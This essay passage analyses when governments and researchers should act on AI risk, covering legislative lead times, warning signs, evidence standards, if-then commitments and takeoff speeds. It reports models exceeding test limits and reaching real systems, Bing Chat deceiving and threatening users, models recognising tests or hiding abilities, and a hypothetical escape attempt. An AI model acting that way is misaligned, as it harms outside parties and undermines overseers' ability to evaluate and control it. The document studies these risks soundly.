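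A long lead time may therefore be a better reason to look for a shorter version of the project, or for a part that would be useful on its own, than to hurry. The full project can still be worthwhile in case AI takes decades, and its prospects are better on Ord's broader distribution, where a five-year project that starts promptly has an 80 per cent chance of being in time. Each year of delay over the first seven years lowers that chance by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with more than 11 points for the two-year task.

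Planners also tend to underestimate L. Brooks blamed the assumption that everything will go well, which is reasonable for one task but not for a chain of them. If a project has ten steps in a row and each has a 90 per cent chance of finishing on time, the chance that all ten finish on time is 35 per cent.

### How long laws and agencies have taken

Recent cases give a rough idea of L for governments.

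| Measure | Start | Result | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Proposal, April 2021 | In force, August 2024 | 3 years 3 months |
| | | Last high-risk rules apply, August 2028 | 7 years 3 months |
| EU Digital Omnibus on AI | Proposal, November 2025 | In force, July 2026 | 8 months |
| California's SB 53 | Bill, January 2025 | Signed, September 2025 | 9 months |
| | | In force, January 2026 | 12 months |
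| UK AI Security Institute | Funding announced, April 2023 | Institute launched, November 2023 | 6 months |
| | | First test results published, May 2024 | 13 months |
| UN rules on autonomous weapons | Talks, from 2013 | Decision to start drafting, November 2026 | 13 years |
| UK Coronavirus Act | Bill, 19 March 2020 | In force, 25 March 2020 | 6 days |

The AI Act regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. Its heaviest duties apply to "high-risk" systems, such as those employers use to choose job applicants. According to the European Parliament research service's briefing *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), parts of the law already apply, and it will take full effect in 2028.

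The EU AI Act's main rules for high-risk systems were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but the technical standards that companies needed in order to comply were not ready. The EU postponed the rules to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products, according to the Brussels Times' *EU pushes back start date for high-risk AI rules in surprise deal*. The European Commission proposed the amending law in November 2025, and it was published in July 2026 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, 2026). It came into force on 27 July, six days before the original deadline (Cooley, *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, 2026).

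Eight months is quick for the EU, but the Omnibus amended an existing law, mostly to give companies more time. It does not suggest that the EU could write new duties and build the bodies to enforce them as quickly.

California's SB 53 requires the developers of the most advanced models to publish how they handle catastrophic risks. Its official timetable is short because much of the work came earlier. The legislature had spent most of 2024 on a more demanding bill, SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed that September. Almost two years passed between the introduction of SB 1047 and the date SB 53 took effect. SB 53 was also easier to implement because leading companies were already publishing similar documents voluntarily.

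Britain set up its AI Safety Institute quickly because it did so without passing a law. Ministers announced £100 million for a taskforce and turned it into the institute (renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025) within about six months. The institute could start hiring and testing at once, but it had no legal power to make a company hand over a model. Governments that want inspectors with that power should expect a lead time closer to that of the AI Act.

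American federal law is slower and less certain. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies. According to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026), most of its measures would take 18 months to start. If Congress passed it in July 2027, those measures would begin in January 2029. In March, Kokotajlo estimated a 28 per cent chance that expert-level AI would have arrived by then. Most bills never pass, so a sample of successful laws makes governments look faster than they are.

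The UN talks on autonomous weapons show how long agreement between rivals can take. The Science Diplomat reported in *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) that experts now have two years to write a text, and governments have not decided whether it will be binding. The United States and Russia have both resisted binding rules, an obstacle that more staff would not have removed.

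At the other extreme, the British Parliament passed the Coronavirus Act in less than a week, when the danger was already visible to everyone. Officials had drafted much of the legislation in the preceding years for an influenza pandemic, and the doctors, police and local authorities who would use the new powers were already in place. Legislatures can pass emergency laws in days, but the usefulness of those laws depends on years of earlier work. A law that gave inspectors emergency access to AI models would achieve little if the government employed nobody who knew how to test them.

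For the start-date rule, the date when a government begins work on a law matters separately from the date when it fixes the law's contents. The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models, the kind that now power chatbots. The Council, which represents the member states, and the Parliament added one while the bill was going through. If the EU had waited to start until chatbots were famous, it would have known more at the outset but had no bill to amend. Legislators learn during a long legislative process, so waiting for better information before starting gains less than it seems to.

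### Collingridge's dilemma

The history of the AI Act fits a problem that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, described in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, governments can change its course fairly easily but do not know what harm it will do. By the time the harm is clear, the technology has become so much a part of the economy that changing it is slow and expensive. One of Collingridge's examples was the car. A British royal commission in the 1900s could have controlled cars with little trouble, but it thought the worst thing about them was the dust they threw up from untarred roads.

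Collingridge recommended decisions that people could correct later and technologies that stayed easy to control, so that mistakes would do less damage. He did not think better forecasting would solve the problem. His recommendation is close to the economists' advice about option value, but it requires more than waiting. To be able to change course on AI in 2030, a society may have to keep hospitals, banks and armies from becoming unable to work without it before then.

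The dilemma seems less severe for some kinds of control than for others. A legislature needs to know quite a lot about a danger to decide which models to ban, but much less to decide that companies should report their safety test results to someone who understands them.

### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock build a strategy on this difference. They recommend that governments avoid heavy regulation for now and spend very large amounts on building the capacity to regulate well if the need becomes clear. They call this "radical optionality", where "radical" refers to the scale of the spending. They think that if transformative AI could arrive within ten years and matter as much as the Industrial Revolution, a measure with a 95 per cent chance of being useless may still be well worth its cost.

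Powers to obtain information come first. Companies would publish some facts about their models and report more sensitive ones privately to an agency, and auditors would later check whether the companies were following their own safety plans. Employees could report serious dangers to the government without losing their jobs, even when nobody had broken a law. Winter and Bullock point out that releasing a model that can find thousands of unknown software flaws would probably have been legal in April 2026, however much damage it did.

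These duties can be light. Under a reporting rule that the Biden administration proposed, about five companies would each have had to send the government an email every few months. Winter and Bullock also propose funding more expert staff, government testing of models, and better protection against model theft. Protection against theft matters because a government cannot decide how people use a model if a foreign power already has a copy.

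They are more selective about legal authority. They want legislatures to let agencies update technical definitions, and they favour "if-then" rules, which impose a duty only after a specified event. They would wait until the danger is clearer before setting substantive limits, such as banning certain models or requiring a licence to build them.

This strategy depends on a warning, as did the government that spent 2 on preparation in the earlier example. It also shortens some lead times more than others. A government that has already hired its inspectors and tested its secure channels may save years, but a new limit on AI development still has to get through the legislature. SB 53 took nine months in a state that had already debated the subject for a year. An if-then rule avoids that delay if legislators can agree on the trigger in advance.

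### Rules that come too soon

People who favour waiting longer fear that early rules will lock in mistakes. Winter and Bullock share much of this fear. In 1992 Congress passed the Audio Home Recording Act to deal with home taping, and personal computers made most of it obsolete almost at once. California's SB 1047 would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train, and changing that threshold would have required a new law. Less than six months after the legislature passed the bill, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading model. The final training run of its base model had apparently cost less than $6 million.

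They propose letting an agency set and revise such thresholds. But the AI Act already gives its regulators considerable freedom of this kind, and its fixed parts still cause problems. Its rules for general-purpose AI apply to models rather than companies, and it is often unclear when a modified model counts as a new one.

The Omnibus shows that governments can return to a law quickly, though not necessarily to fix it. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that the AI Act regulates too much and demands too much of high-risk systems, and that the amendments were mostly cosmetic and bought time. If so, legislatures may find it easier to postpone a bad rule than to correct it, which is a reason to keep detailed duties out of early laws. This reason is weaker for a reporting duty, because companies lose little if the government asks for the wrong information and changes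 the form a year later.

A decision not to regulate can lock in mistakes too. In 2025 Congress considered a bill that would have barred states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years, with no federal law to replace them. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban. Congress passed only 27 bills into law in 2023, so the ban might have been very hard to repeal.

### Powers that outlast their purpose

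The other main objection is that governments may misuse the powers they build up. An agency with many inspectors may look for something to regulate, and a government with leverage over AI companies may use it against its opponents. Winter and Bullock reply that they mostly propose building the ability to gather information and hire people, which is harder to abuse than the power to shut a company down. They also want elected politicians to supervise the agencies closely. Such supervision would do more to restrain an overzealous agency than an abusive government, because the politicians may be the ones directing the abuse.

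Because of this danger, Winter and Bullock leave wider emergency powers out of their plan. Their example is the dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, in which the government designated the company a supply-chain risk after the two disagreed about how the military could use its models. Winter and Bullock think the government was punishing a company for a lawful negotiating position, but they admit that officials might need to take the same steps quickly in a real emergency. In September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). Broadening such a power in advance is risky if courts will uphold its use in a dispute like this one.

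A government without emergency powers may have to ask for them when there is no time to debate safeguards. The Coronavirus Act suggests a compromise in which officials draft an emergency law in advance, with an expiry date and regular votes to renew it, and the legislature passes it only when it is needed. This delays the powers by a few days but leaves no standing power to abuse in the meantime.

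An agency can also fall under the influence of the companies it watches. It needs staff who understand the newest models, and most of those people work at the companies or hope to. Britain has made hiring researchers from leading laboratories one of its institute's main targets. These researchers bring knowledge and perhaps some sympathy for former colleagues. Publishing part of the information helps because it lets academics and campaigners check whether the agency is ignoring something. Letting the industry regulate itself would not avoid the problem. Winter and Bullock note that a group of companies can write good safety standards but cannot force a company outside the group to follow them.

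The opposite danger is that a later government will dismantle the capacity before anyone needs it. The Biden administration's reporting rule never took effect, because President Trump revoked the order behind it and officials then dropped the proposal. None of the companies it covered had objected to the basic idea. A funder who counts on an agency being ready in 2032 should allow for the chance that it will have closed by then, and might prefer to train people who could also work for a university, a company or another government.

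## Whether the danger will be visible in time

A government that trains inspectors and then waits is relying on a warning. Some sign of the danger has to appear before the worst harm does, and people with the power to act have to recognise it and have enough time to respond. If each of these three steps has a 75 per cent chance of happening once the one before it has, the chance of all three is about 42 per cent, just under the 43 per cent at which waiting broke even in the earlier safety example.

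### How a warning can fail

A dangerous system may show no sign of trouble until it fails. Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, give the example of the space shuttle Challenger. Nine successful launches led engineers to neglect safety warnings before the tenth, in 1986, when the shuttle exploded. Unlike a shuttle, an AI model may also behave differently when it is being tested. Anthropic acknowledged in its August *Risk Report* (2026) that its models might recognise tests more often than it believed, that they might have stronger hidden abilities than it knew of, and that their abilities and behaviour might change suddenly as models grew.

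A sign can also appear without anyone noticing. In January 2026, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 gained unauthorised access to a real computer system during a cybersecurity test. The testers had told the model it was in a simulation with no internet connection, but they had set up the test wrongly. Anthropic didn't find out until August, although the evidence had been in its own files for about seven months. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), a search of about 141,000 test records had turned up three similar incidents by the end of July but missed this one. Staff discovered the missing records while collecting material to share with METR. They then searched about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

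Safeguard failures can also go unnoticed. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) notes that one of Anthropic's filters against chemical and biological misuse had a gap for eleven months before the company noticed.

Even a sign that everyone recognises may come too late. If the first convincing sign came a year before a catastrophe and Congress passed the SAFE AI Act the same day, most of the Act's measures would still come too late, because they need 18 months to start. Companies can move faster. OpenAI's leaders say the company paused training and evaluation of its top models in September, according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026).

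### Yudkowsky's argument that no alarm will sound

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, made the best-known case against waiting for a sign in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017). He argued that people will not agree until it is too late that artificial general intelligence (AGI, AI with roughly the full range of human mental abilities) is close.

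The argument starts from a 1968 psychology experiment in which Latané and Darley had students fill in a questionnaire while smoke entered the room. Five of the eight groups of three did nothing, even when the smoke made them cough. Students who were alone responded 75 per cent of the time, but those sitting with two actors who ignored the smoke responded only 10 per cent. People look to others to see whether there is an emergency, while everyone is trying to look calm.

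A fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke under a door, but everyone hears it and knows that everyone else has heard it, so nobody feels foolish for leaving. Yudkowsky thinks many people who would rather wait to work on AI safety are hoping for a similar event that will make it respectable to worry.

Experts cannot be counted on to give advance warning. In 1901 Wilbur Wright told his brother that powered flight was fifty years away, and two years later they flew. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90 per cent confident that a chain reaction in uranium was impossible, three years before he oversaw the first one. People who don't yet see how to do something tend to say it is decades away, whether it is actually decades away or only two years. Anyone outside the leading project knows even less. Researchers also estimate how long a breakthrough will take from how hard their work feels with today's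 tools, although better tools may soon make the same work easy.

At one conference, Yudkowsky asked a panel of well-known AI researchers to name the least impressive thing that they were confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them answered. One predicted that AI would score no more than 80 to 90 per cent on Winograd schemas, short puzzles in which a reader needs common sense to work out what a pronoun refers to. The best score at the time was between 50 and 60 per cent. A few months later, researchers had raised it to as much as 70 per cent, which did not yet contradict the forecast.

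Yudkowsky also cites a survey of 352 researchers. Those asked when machines could do every occupation gave a median of 121 years, while those asked about every task gave a median of 44 years. Yudkowsky concluded that the respondents had no real model of the future. One reader's less damning explanation was that the first group had just been asked when machines could do several easier occupations, and gave a later date for all occupations to be consistent.

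People can discount even a great achievement in AI. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, observers learned partly that computers had improved and partly that chess needed less general intelligence than they had thought. A reader of the essay compared the wait for AGI to rolling a twenty-sided die until it shows a one. The expected wait is always twenty more rolls, even just before the final roll.

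Much of this has held up. *What is an "AGI fire alarm"?*, an introductory article, points out that AI has passed proposed milestones such as chess, Go and making art without most people concluding that AGI was imminent. It suggests that an event such as winning a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad could serve as an alarm if people agreed beforehand on what it would mean. AI systems reached gold-medal standard in 2025 and have since solved open research problems, yet serious forecasters still disagree by many years about when AI will transform the world.

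But it has become much more acceptable to sound worried. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down, and OpenAI's chief scientist has since said that companies must agree on a stopping point. Yudkowsky allowed that people might start speaking openly very shortly before the end, so it is hard to say whether the change counts against the argument or means the end is near.

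The argument is also about when AGI will arrive, while a government mainly needs to know whether a system is dangerous. Nor does a government need everyone to agree, since a majority of legislators can pass a law while the rest still doubt the danger. Yudkowsky's most useful demand may therefore be that anyone who proposes to do nothing yet should have a schedule showing what they will start, and when. He borrows this from the computer scientist Stuart Russell's comparison of AGI with aliens who are due to land in thirty years.

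### Smaller failures as warnings

Many people who reject the idea of a single alarm still expect warning shots, meaning failures that reveal a danger without causing a catastrophe. An AI that tried to escape from a laboratory and failed would be one. On this view, early dangerous systems will be clumsy, so people will catch them misbehaving while the damage is still small.

Events in 2026 support the first part of this. Britain's AI Security Institute asked Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. In 9 of 43 attempts, the model went beyond what the test allowed and affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). The institute had deliberately given the model internet access, as it routinely did with models at the time, but it has since stopped doing so.

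That is a real change in practice, and it came quickly, but the institute was already looking for problems. People further away could more easily dispute what such events meant. Anthropic told Congress in a letter that the incidents in its own tests were best understood as the result of the wrong setup, "rather than evidence of misaligned goals". Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, reports that the company later retreated from the letter. Its first explanation had some basis, since Claude had been told that the systems it attacked were simulated. This is close to what Yudkowsky meant by smoke that people can always argue about.

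Companies may also fix a failure without explaining it. In February 2023, users found that Microsoft's Bing Chat sometimes deceived and threatened them. Casper and colleagues complain that Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong. Other developers therefore learned much less from the incident than they could have.

The record of legislatures is mixed. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he called for an approach based on "empirical evidence and science". Members of Congress had urged the veto partly because there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. A year later Newsom signed SB 53, though no AI disaster had happened in between. The bill's lighter duties probably mattered more than any incident. By early December, Congress had passed no law on advanced AI in response to the summer's incidents. It still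 might, but a government shouldn't assume that a small failure will persuade people who weren't worried before.

Safety work can make warning shots rarer. Halberstadt (2026), in *Stop boycotting alignment roles!*, describes a dispute over whether researchers should improve the behaviour of current models. Critics say this work is unlikely to succeed on superintelligence, helps companies release models sooner, and reduces the chance of a failure alarming enough to make people pause. Defenders reply that it teaches researchers a lot and may at least let them use the next generation or two of AI safely, including for alignment research. Leaving a known fault in place in the hope of a useful accident seems hard to justify, because nobody can be sure the accident will be small. Researchers can keep much of the evidence by recording and publishing the failure before they fix it.

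### How much evidence to ask for

More than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio write the International AI Safety Report for governments. The report, whose latest edition came out in February 2026, describes an "evidence dilemma". AI improves quickly, but evidence about its risks arrives slowly and is hard to interpret. A government that acts too early may become stuck with measures that don't work, while one that waits for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed to serious harm.

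Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors proposed one way to handle this in *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024). They thought a risk should meet a high standard of evidence before governments adopt "highly committal" policies against it. In the meantime, researchers would list the ways AI could cause harm and measure how much each adds to existing dangers. They would also list possible policies and draw up a plan matching responses to circumstances.

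The earlier safety example shows that requiring strong evidence before acting can be worse than acting without a test. Suppose the government can run a test before deciding whether to start its programme, with no significant delay to the work. The scores of dangerous and safe systems both follow a bell curve, with dangerous systems scoring one standard deviation higher on average. If the government acts only on a score that a safe system would reach 5 per cent of the time, a common standard in science, it will miss 74 per cent of real dangers. Its expected cost will be 16.8, compared with 14 if it skips the test and acts at once.

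If the government instead chooses the cut-off with the lowest expected loss, it will catch 86 per cent of real dangers and reduce the expected loss to 12.2, but it will also act on 52 per cent of safe systems. If the potential loss is 1,000 rather than 100, the best cut-off is so low that the government would act on more than 99 per cent of safe systems, so the test hardly affects the decision.

*The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) uses the same method, signal detection theory, to work out when waiting makes sense. It compares the expected loss from wrongly blocking a technology with the expected loss from wrongly allowing it. If the ratio of the first to the second is very low, a government should intervene immediately, and if it is very high, it should allow the technology. In between, it should wait and monitor. The width of that middle range depends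 on how well current science can tell dangerous technologies from safe ones. If science can't tell them apart at all, waiting is pointless and the decision depends only on the expected losses. Kaivanto adds that people who distrust the scientists are in effect in this position, so each side follows its own view of the losses. More evidence from those scientists won't make a risk visible to people who distrust them.

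Casper and colleagues accept that a lack of evidence can be a reason to postpone what they call substantive regulation, which limits what companies may do. But they think it is a reason to hurry with process regulation, which makes companies document and disclose what they are doing. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. For AI, Casper and colleagues list 15 process measures, including registering the most advanced models, having outsiders assess their risks, reporting serious incidents and protecting whistleblowers.

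Their main reason is that the existing evidence covers some risks better than others. Researchers can easily measure whether a chatbot insults an ethnic group, but subtler biases in its word choice are harder to measure and get less attention. There is no data on harms that have never happened before. Companies that may face regulation produce or fund much of the research, and they have a legal reason not to put their concerns in writing, because those documents could later be used against them in court. Governments could therefore wait a long time for these companies to volunteer evidence of danger.

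Casper and colleagues also describe how the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more research to delay regulation. They point out that five members of Bommasani's group had company ties that the group's article didn't disclose. That is a fair criticism of the disclosure, but it doesn't show that the argument is wrong. The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Both support a registry, testing and incident reports, but Bommasani's group doesn't say what regulators should do to bring them about.

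The strongest point in favour of Casper and colleagues is that a mistake would do little harm, which also favours Winter and Bullock's reporting duties. If a threshold based on training cost or computing power is too crude, a few companies will fill in forms unnecessarily. Opponents worry that the information will lead to heavier rules later. Casper and colleagues reply that this would happen only if the information persuaded people, as evidence is meant to do.

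They say less about evidence that is dangerous to publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) omits most of the evidence METR found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it to avoid helping other developers. Casper and colleagues would give the full documents to regulators and a redacted version to the public. Regulators could then see the danger, but the legislators who have to vote on the response might not, because they would have only the redacted version.

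### If-then commitments

Winter and Bullock's if-then rules have a voluntary counterpart, the if-then commitment, in which a company promises to adopt certain safeguards if a model reaches a certain level of ability. For example, a company might promise that if a model can give a novice serious help in making a biological weapon, it won't release the model until the safeguards reliably block such requests. People who disagree about when models will reach that level, or whether they ever will, can still agree on the promise. The company pays for the full safeguards only if they are needed, and it chooses them before it has a profitable model to protect.

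If-then commitments partly answer Yudkowsky. A reader of his essay observed that people obey fire alarms because they have practised since childhood, and suggested choosing some advance in AI and training people to respond to it. An if-then commitment does this with a test result. It can settle how the company will respond, even though it doesn't settle what the result means.

The trigger has to come well before the danger. Suppose an ability doubles every four months and the safeguard takes a year to build. The ability will double three times during that year, so the company must set the trigger at one-eighth of the dangerous level. If progress speeds up and the ability doubles every two months, the trigger should be at one sixty-fourth. A trigger that was cautious when the company chose it can come too late if progress speeds up.

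Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is a prominent set of these commitments. Both the "if" and the "then" were tested in 2026, and the "then" became weaker. Mowshowitz reports that the AI safety advocate Nathan Calvin complained that the policy's third version no longer commits Anthropic to slow or stop on its own if it cannot show that the risks are acceptable. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility. A company that stops alone does lose ground to less careful rivals, but a promise it can drop when keeping it hurts its business is little use to a government that is relying on it.

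It became harder to check whether a model had reached a trigger. To show that a model is below one, evaluators need tasks that it fails. In June, METR (2026) gave Claude Mythos 5 38 of METR's hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. METR still thought the model was probably unable to automate several weeks of leading research reliably, but it based that view partly on past trends and information from Anthropic. It would have needed harder tasks to reach that view from testing alone.

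Anthropic's threshold for AI that speeds up AI research illustrates the difficulty of judging risk once no useful tests remain. The company concluded in February that the risk from automated research was very low. METR replied in *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* that the report did not adequately support this conclusion. By August the company had revised the threshold and publicly acknowledged a large speed-up from AI, though less than twofold. According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version gave a best estimate just below twofold, with a higher true figure considered plausible. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 times from one of the company's indicators.

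No real measurement can distinguish 1.97 from 2. If the estimate had a standard error of 0.2, the chance that the true figure was above 2 would be 44 per cent. A government should therefore ask a company how likely it is to have crossed a threshold, instead of accepting a yes or no. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

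Five days later, Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. The policy counts both expected and observed acceleration. The company said it had based the decision on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones.

Acting on an expectation instead of waiting for a visible risk is sensible when safeguards take time to build. But it also gives the company more discretion, because a forecast is even harder for outsiders to check than a measurement. A company that expected slower progress could have looked at the same models and announced nothing. If METR was right about the July models, a trigger based on observation might have been met several months earlier.

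METR also examined whether Anthropic's models might cause a catastrophe by pursuing aims of their own. In August, Anthropic had raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low". In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that the risk was probably low as of July. Their main reason was that the models were not capable enough to do catastrophic harm, and they relied less on safeguards or alignment training. They were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public report also made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

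Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could have vetoed their review, though it removed nothing. Their conclusion is reassuring about the models of July 2026, but less so as models become more capable. If a later model can cause a catastrophe, a government will have to rely on safeguards and alignment training, the parts of the case that the reviewers found least convincing.

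Better tests would help, but every available method can miss problems. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) describes fixed tests, monitoring during training and use, and audits in which people try to provoke bad behaviour. Fixed tests can reveal only problems that someone thought to look for, and monitoring can miss problems that look like ordinary work. Using several methods together reduces the chance that all of them miss the same failure, but nobody can yet calculate by how much.

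### The dispute over perplexity

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a trigger based on a model's perplexity after pretraining, the first stage of training. This trigger doesn't depend on writing harder tests. Perplexity measures how well the model predicts text. If the model gives the correct next fragment of text a probability p, its loss on that fragment is −ln p, and perplexity is e raised to the average loss. A perplexity of 2 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments.

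The Rupture Brief reports that OpenAI's loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and that its models began solving open mathematical problems at about 0.76. This is a fall in perplexity from 2.7 to 2.1. The measure improves smoothly and is hard to max out, so companies could agree on a series of limits in advance. Each would promise not to cross a limit until it had reached a certain milestone in understanding and monitoring its models. But the limits would be difficult to choose, because nobody could have predicted from the loss alone that models would start doing original mathematics at 0.76.

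In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), Mowshowitz considers perplexity a good candidate for one measure among several. A METR employee whom Mowshowitz quotes was unsure it was the right measure but thought it much better than computing power, because much of the recent acceleration seems to come from using computing power more efficiently. A limit on computing power would miss those efficiency gains, while a limit on perplexity would include the ones that improve pretraining.

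In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) responded for Anthropic by publishing its own loss figures and explaining why loss alone makes a poor limit. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve problems and act as assistants. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, about 0.904, so a limit on loss would have treated them as equals, although they score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's index of capabilities. Kaplan also thinks companies could easily game a limit on loss, and that a limit on pretraining would push them towards more reinforcement learning, which may be more dangerous.

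The two companies' figures aren't comparable either, because each measures loss on its own private code. An outside body could fix this by testing every company's models on the same unpublished text, though it would need access to models before they had finished training. Neither of OpenAI's essays names an outside verifier. Anthropic plans to let independent evaluators from several organisations work inside the company, with access similar to that of its own risk teams. According to Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, they would check how much AI research AI itself is doing, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its computing power. It would be harder to set a single limit on these figures than on perplexity, but they would also reflect progress made after pretraining. The arrangement is voluntary, so a government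 that wanted to rely on it would need a law to stop the company from removing the evaluators.

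## Why early work may belong to fast takeoff scenarios

Independent evaluators, new laws and worried voters would add to safety efforts, but only if there is time for them to have an effect. In 2014, Cotton-Barratt and Ord argued that a slow takeoff would provide that time. The danger would come to seem imminent, and the public might support safety work at least as strongly as it supports work on climate change. They thought this could perhaps lead to hundreds of times as much safety work as people had done before. In a takeoff lasting a few weeks, almost none of that help would come in time.

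Suppose a small group does 100 researcher-years of work before AI reaches human level. If takeoff is slow and the rest of society adds another 20,000, the group will have done about half a per cent of the total. If takeoff is fast and society adds little, the group will have done nearly all the work. Cotton-Barratt and Ord concluded that safety researchers should generally aim their work at fast takeoffs because it adds most there.

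They considered whether early work might still be valuable in a slow takeoff because some research has to happen in sequence. They expected the quantity of later work to outweigh this, and noted that a slow takeoff also leaves more time for long chains of research. People working then would also be less nearsighted. But if Soares is right that parts of alignment could take 25 years however many people help, even a ten-year takeoff would be too short, so someone would have to start those parts early.

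### Why strategy should not assume a fast takeoff

Cotton-Barratt and Ord limited this advice to technical research. They thought it would be a mistake to assume a fast takeoff when choosing a strategy, because the strategy may affect how likely a fast takeoff is.

Suppose there is a 30 per cent chance that takeoff will be fast, and that a fast takeoff has a 50 per cent chance of ending in catastrophe, compared with 10 per cent for a slow one. The total risk is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7 × 0.1, or 22 per cent. A research programme that lowered the chance of catastrophe in a fast takeoff to 45 per cent would reduce the total by 1.5 percentage points. A policy that lowered the chance of a fast takeoff to 20 per cent would reduce it by 4 points. A planner who assumed a fast takeoff would see no benefit in that policy.

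Assuming that takeoff will be fast can even reverse the advice. Some safety researchers opposed neuromorphic AI, which copies the structure of the brain, because it would be hard to understand and control. That is a good objection if takeoff is certain to be fast. But a system that is hard to understand may also be less able to improve itself, which would make a fast takeoff less likely. Cotton-Barratt and Ord thought this might be a reason to prefer neuromorphic AI. They also worried that warnings about self-improving AI might encourage someone to build it.

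In 2014 they thought the safety community had absorbed their advice about research better than their advice about slowing takeoff. In 2026 a reader of Ord's *Broad Timelines* similarly complained that people put too much work into solving alignment and not enough into gaining more time.

### A model of scarce effort

*Allocating risk mitigation across time* (Cotton-Barratt, 2015) models this reasoning. It compares early and late arrivals of AI instead of fast and slow takeoffs, but the logic is the same because an early arrival also leaves less time for other people to help. An early arrival ("soon") means roughly human-level AI within 20 years of 2015, and a late one ("later") means 20 to 70 years after 2015.

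The model treats the difficulty of the safety problem as unknown. If solving it could take anything from 10 to 100,000 researcher-years, and the true figure is equally likely to fall within each tenfold step of that range, then each of the four steps has a 25 per cent chance of containing it. Increasing total effort from 10 researcher-years to 100 therefore raises the chance of success by 25 percentage points and takes 90 researcher-years, while the same gain takes 90,000 researcher-years when effort goes from 10,000 to 100,000.

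The chance of success therefore rises steadily with the logarithm of x, the total work done:

P(success) = a + b ln x.

One more unit of work raises this chance by about b/x, so an extra unit is worth a tenth as much when the total is ten times as large. Its value in a given scenario also depends on p, the probability of the scenario, and n, the relevance of today's work to it. If r is the total work the problem will receive by the deadline, the two scenarios compare as follows:

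value of early work / value of later work = (p_soon / p_later) × (n_soon / n_later) × (r_later / r_soon).

These three ratios measure likelihood, relevance and the relative scarcity of other work. "Early work" and "later work" here mean work aimed at an early or a later arrival, though people do both today. Cotton-Barratt left b out because it would probably be similar for both problems.

Researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute supplied guesses for each ratio. The median guesses were 0.22 for likelihood, 1.5 for relevance and 10 for scarcity, which gives

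0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3.

An extra unit of work addressing an early arrival was worth about three times as much as one addressing a later arrival, even though the researchers thought a later arrival was four to five times as likely.

This calculation assumes that work today has no effect on how much other people do later. Cotton-Barratt also tried the opposite assumption, that each field grows exponentially because existing work attracts more. If people have already done 100 researcher-years on a problem, one more makes the field 1 per cent larger, and it stays 1 per cent larger until the deadline. With logarithmic returns, that 1 per cent is worth the same whether the field ends up with a thousand researcher-years or a million. The future total no longer matters, but the past total does, because an extra unit is a larger share of a smaller field. The median guess was that later AI had received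 three times as much past work as early AI, so the ratio became

0.22 × 3 = 0.66.

Work on the later problem was now worth about one and a half times as much.

Cotton-Barratt designed the two versions to err in opposite directions and expected the truth to lie between them. Working on one scenario was not several orders of magnitude more valuable than working on the other, so an unusually good project for one could easily beat a typical project for the other. The results also suggested that people working on the later problem should focus on attracting more help. They gave weaker support to the idea that early scenarios deserved more attention than they were getting.

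The individual guesses varied so much that multiplying the lowest guess for each ratio in the first version gives 0.12, while multiplying the highest gives 153. The guess about scarcity is also easy to get wrong, because an average can mislead. If the later problem is equally likely to attract 1,000 or 10,000 researcher-years, the average is 5,500, but an extra researcher-year has the same expected value as it would with a total of about 1,800, because most of its value comes from the case in which the field stays small.

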